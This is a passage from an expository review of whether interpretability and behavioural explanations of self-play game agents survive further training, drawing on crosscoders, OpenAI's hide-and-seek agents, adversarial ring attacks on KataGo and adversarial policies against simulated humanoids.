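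Probes can find only the concepts that a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, like the one used to analyse the Diplomacy transcripts, finds features without a predefined list. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder for each snapshot, they have to work out which features in one correspond to which features in another.

A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for several snapshots at once. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) used crosscoders to follow how language models acquire linguistic representations. Each feature has one decoder vector per snapshot, which describes how the feature contributes to that snapshot's internal activity. If the vector has length *n*₁ in the old snapshot and *n*₂ in the new one, then the relative decoder norm is

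*n*₂ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

A value near 0 means the feature belongs mainly to the old snapshot, and a value near 1 means it belongs mainly to the new one. Shared features have values around 0.5. Lengths of 3 and 1 give a value of 0.25, so the feature is present in both snapshots but is weaker in the new one.

The score depends only on the lengths of a feature's vectors, not their directions. A feature whose vectors have length 2 in both snapshots scores 0.5 even if the vectors are at right angles. The crosscoder would then classify the feature as shared, and a probe refitted to the new snapshot would succeed, but a probe that uses the old direction would detect nothing. Researchers should also compare the directions before claiming that the encoding has survived.

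*Crosscoding Through Time* also used a difference in log-probabilities to measure how much features mattered for the models' correct behaviour. This comes closer to testing whether the network uses a feature than reading the feature's activity does.

*Learning to Read Out* (2026) extended the idea to many snapshots from the Pythia and OLMo-2 language model families. For one small Pythia model, the researchers compared a single dictionary of 8,192 features with 32 separate dictionaries of the same size, one per snapshot. They called a feature active if its decoder vector was longer than 0.01 in at least one snapshot. An active feature may therefore have existed only briefly, so counting the features that survived an update would require the decoder vectors' lengths before and after the update.

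Neither study involved co-evolving opponents. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict existing text, which doesn't change in response to the model. Researchers could still use the method in a league by giving every snapshot the same saved game situations. They would need situations from both early and late games, because a crosscoder fitted only to early games would miss features that respond only to the later opponents' play.

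### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) provides one of the clearest records of whether behavioural and functional explanations survive further training. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with movable boxes and ramps. Agents could lock an object in place so that only their own team could unlock it.

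Each game had one to three hiders and one to three seekers. The seekers could not move for the first 40% of the game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 point for every step in which all of them were hidden and lost 1 point for every step in which a seeker saw any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. The agents went through six strategies, most of which involved the boxes or ramps, even though they earned no points for using these objects.

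| Strategy | Appeared after about | What the other side learnt next |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | – | – |
| Hiders build a fort from boxes | 25 million games | Seekers climb in using a ramp |
| Seekers use ramps | 100 million games | Hiders move the ramps away and lock them |
| Hiders lock the ramps | 110 million games | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort |
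| Seekers ride boxes | 380 million games | Hiders lock the boxes as well |
| Hiders lock ramps and boxes | Later | – |

These numbers are approximate. In a separate comparison of training settings, the default model took 132 million games to learn to lock the ramps. Seekers could ride boxes, which Baker and colleagues call surfing, because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. A seeker on top of a box could hold on to it and take it along.

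"Hiders lock the ramps because this keeps the seekers out of the fort" was a good account after 110 million games. After 380 million, locking the ramps still stopped the seekers from dragging one to the fort, but it no longer kept them out, because they could use a locked ramp to get onto a box. The hiders still locked the ramps in the final phase, so the description of their behaviour remained true, but the explanation of its function had to change because the fort was now safe only if they locked the boxes too.

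The hiders learnt to build forts early and were still building them in the final phase, after the seekers had found two new ways of getting in. The explanation that a fort helps the hiders by blocking the seekers' view also remained true, although the hiders had to do more and more to protect the fort.

It is harder to say whether the seekers kept their original skill with ramps. Once hiders locked the ramps every time, seekers seldom had a loose ramp to carry, so ordinary games can't show whether they could still carry one. A fixed-state probe with a loose ramp beside a fort would test this. Part of the skill certainly survived, because riding a box begins with climbing a ramp.

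Average reward would have been a poor test of the hiders' final strategy, locking the boxes. Their reward kept falling even after they learnt to do this, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of three locked 36% more boxes than a single hider. A researcher who expected locking to raise the average reward might have wrongly rejected the claim that it kept seekers out.

The hiders and seekers also shared one set of parameters in the reported experiments, so whenever the seekers learnt something, the network that controlled the hiders changed too. An internal explanation of how hiders build forts could therefore become wrong because of what the seekers had learnt, even if the forts looked the same. Baker and colleagues found that agents with separate parameters went through the same six stages but needed more training data.

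### Skills outside the game

Baker and colleagues tested a policy from each of the six phases on new tasks in the same simulated world. For most tasks, they reset the policy's final layer and trained it further, so the results show how useful the earlier learning was, not what the policy could do without that training.

In one task, the agent had to find a box, lock it and return to its starting point. Performance rose with every phase, and the policy from the last phase did 20% better than the one from the first. The agents' memory for places therefore seems to have persisted after the contests in which they developed it.

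In another task, the agent watched six boxes move left or right until a wall hid them, and the researchers tested whether its memory contained the number of boxes on each side. They froze the policy and trained a new classifier, or refitted probe, on its memory state. The probe did extremely well on the policy from the first phase, when the agents were only running and chasing, and much worse on the policies from every later phase.

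On building tasks, performance depended little on which phase a policy came from. The policy from the first phase, which had never used tools in hide-and-seek, did about as well as the others. Fort building was one of the most durable behaviours in the game, but it gave the agents little advantage in learning to build something else. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled for further training to reuse easily. An explanation such as "the agent has learnt to build shelters" might therefore hold across hundreds of millions of games and still overstate how general the skill is.

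### KataGo's weakness after retraining

Explanations of a program's weaknesses need a different test, since developers may train the program specifically to remove those weaknesses. The developers of KataGo, a Go program that learnt by self-play, have done this more than once. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. Human amateurs could beat this adversary, so it wasn't winning by playing Go well.

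The attack also worked, without further training, on several other strong Go programs, and human experts learnt to carry it out, so the weakness was not specific to one snapshot.

KataGo's developer began training against it in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with such rings. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the retrained networks and tried two defences of their own. The table shows how often the strongest ring attacks won. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches ahead before it moves.

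| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, retrained for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with further positions added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New network with a different architecture | 65,536 | 78% |

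More search generally makes KataGo harder to beat, so rows with different visit counts are not directly comparable. Each row after the first also involves an adversary that had trained further, and some of these adversaries trained longer than others. The rise from 47% to 65% therefore doesn't mean that retraining made KataGo worse.

Whether an explanation survived further training depends on how it is worded. "KataGo loses to the adversary from 2022" stopped being true, because the retrained networks defended well against that adversary. "KataGo misjudges large rings in a way that an opponent can learn to exploit" held for every network in the table. The second claim is broader but still specific enough for a person to use. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could reproduce the attacks on the retrained networks.

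To check the broader claim, researchers have to train a new adversary each time with the same attack procedure. If they had reused the old adversary, they would have concluded that the weakness was gone. Testing therefore takes much more computation than playing a few hundred games, though the adversaries still needed far less than the programs they beat.

Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, they trained KataGo until it could resist the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved version. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against a frozen adversary and the rest were self-play. With a moderate amount of search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. Each new adversary could also beat the earlier versions of KataGo, so the two sides weren't cycling through the same strategies.

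Three of the nine adversaries did fairly poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, which made those versions look robust. The last adversary then beat all three versions, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training. The decline of AlphaStar's main exploiters is ambiguous for the same reason.

All nine adversaries used rings, but the rings differed in size, location and contents. People see these differences as minor and defend against each in much the same way. KataGo seems to have learnt to defend against particular forms of the attack without learning the general principle. A further adversary, trained from an early starting point without access to the intermediate versions, also used a ring. The defence had some effect, since this adversary won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

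KataGo's developer had suggested that the weakness came from its convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. On this explanation, the network had learnt a local method for judging whether a group was safe, and the method failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in a Go program they trained with a vision transformer, which doesn't process the board this way. Convolution was therefore not the cause, although the transformer might have learnt a similarly faulty method in another way.

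Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that plays only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spot, so it rarely loses because of that blind spot. This is a functional explanation. They suggest that training against a population of strategies might help, but they did not test it. The latest KataGo network in their experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates do not apply to networks trained since.

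### New opponents and a network's activity

An internal explanation can also fail while the snapshot stays the same. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) used simulated humanoid robots that had learnt to compete through self-play. In one game, a runner had to cross a line while a blocker tried to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of games. The researchers trained another blocker as an adversary, which fell to the ground in a contorted position, never stood up, and won 86%.

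The runner won 99% of its games against the adversary when it was given a fixed, typical value in place of the adversary's actual position, so the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by physically blocking it. Against the normal blocker, the same change raised the runner's losses from 47% of games to 78%.

The researchers then recorded the activity of the victims' policy networks over 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They fitted a statistical model to the activity in games against one normal opponent and measured how likely the other recordings were under that model. The activity against adversaries was much less likely than the activity against normal opponents, and it typically varied more from one moment to the next.

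This matters for any internal explanation tested only against the training opponents. Suppose a unit in the runner's network is active whenever a standing blocker leans left. When a blocker lies on the ground, the unit still performs the same calculation, but its activity may no longer indicate which way the blocker is leaning. The claim about the unit would then be wrong, even though training hadn't changed any parameters. Testing the old snapshot against the new opponents, as in the crossed comparison, would reveal this.

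Unfamiliar activity alone doesn't explain why the runner lost. Opponents that moved at random or not at all were also unlike anything in the runner's training, but they won less than 1% of games. The adversary had found particular observations that led the runner to act badly.

Further training protected the victim against that adversary, but the researchers then trained a new one that beat it. Unlike the first, the new adversary physically interfered with the victim, so the old explanation no longer described how the victim lost. KataGo, by contrast, still had much the same weakness after retraining.

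### Does knowledge fixed by the rules last longer?

Knowledge that depends only on a game's rules may outlast strategic preferences. In the invented game, for example, new opponents can change which plan is best but not how often Rush beats Expand.

AlphaZero seems to fit this hypothesis. In later networks, probes could still find chess concepts that are computable from the board, while opening preferences changed during training and differed between runs. But the test for concepts was less strict, because the researchers refitted the probes for each snapshot. A concept could pass even if the network had come to represent it differently, whereas a preference had to stay the same. A fair comparison would use the same probes across snapshots, and some concepts might then fail.

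The box-counting results from hide-and-seek are a counterexample. Boxes continue to exist behind a wall in every phase of training, whatever the opponents' strategy, but the policies became worse at representing how many boxes had gone each way. Baker and colleagues don't explain why. The later games may have given agents less reason to keep track of hidden boxes, or the information may have remained in a form that the new classifier couldn't read.

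KataGo is a different kind of counterexample. It shows that a network can fail to learn facts that follow from the rules of its game, and that such mistakes can last as long as correct knowledge. The rules of Go determine whether a ring of stones can escape capture, but KataGo misjudged such positions and stayed unreliable on them through more than a year of retraining. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that exploited a rule directly. Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, and their adversary got KataGo to give away two stones in a situation where this rule then stopped it from recapturing. KataGo had trained with the rule, and its network even receives an input that marks the forbidden moves, but the adversary still won 91% of games at 512 visits.

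Strategic behaviour can also last a long time. Fort building survived because blocking the seekers' view still helped the hiders against every strategy the seekers discovered. Training put less pressure on networks to keep their opening preferences, since Black has more than one good reply to the Ruy Lopez and a network loses little by switching between them.

These cases suggest that whether a behaviour lasts depends more on whether later games keep rewarding it, or punishing its absence, than on whether it depends on the rules. Fort building kept being rewarded, and self-play seldom punished KataGo's mistake about rings. This pattern is tentative because it comes from a few cases in different games, none of which the researchers chose for this purpose.

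None of these studies tested the hypothesis directly in a league. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) could make such a test easier. It describes cooperating agents whose estimates of each action's value have to pass through a small set of learnt concepts. Each agent derives its concepts from what it has seen and done. The network estimates how likely each concept is to be present, then weights the concepts according to a summary of all the agents' concepts. A researcher could compare the same concept before and after an update to see whether its meaning or weight had changed.

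Training requires the concepts to contain enough information to reconstruct the agent's observations, but it doesn't fix what each concept means. The third concept might indicate a nearby enemy in one snapshot and an injured teammate in the next. Sun and colleagues tested their method on cooperative tasks, including small StarCraft battles, where the agents do not face a league of learning opponents.

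A direct test would start with a list of claims about one league snapshot, sorted in advance into claims settled by the rules of the game and claims about strategy. The researcher would then train two copies of the snapshot further, one in the league and one against frozen copies of its old opponents. The second copy would show how many claims fail because of further training alone. Each claim would have to pass the same test as before, and claims about the policy's internals would be tested with the same probes, unchanged.

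Suppose there are 40 claims of each kind, with the following invented results.

| | Survive with frozen opponents | Survive in the league |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about the rules | 36 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Claims about strategy | 34 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

The changing opponents would then account for the loss of about two claims about the rules and 12 about strategy, which would support the hypothesis. If the researcher had trained only the league copy, all 18 failed claims about strategy would have seemed to fail because the opponents changed, although six of them fail even when the opponents stay the same. The claims all concern one network and may fail together, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with several snapshots and training runs.
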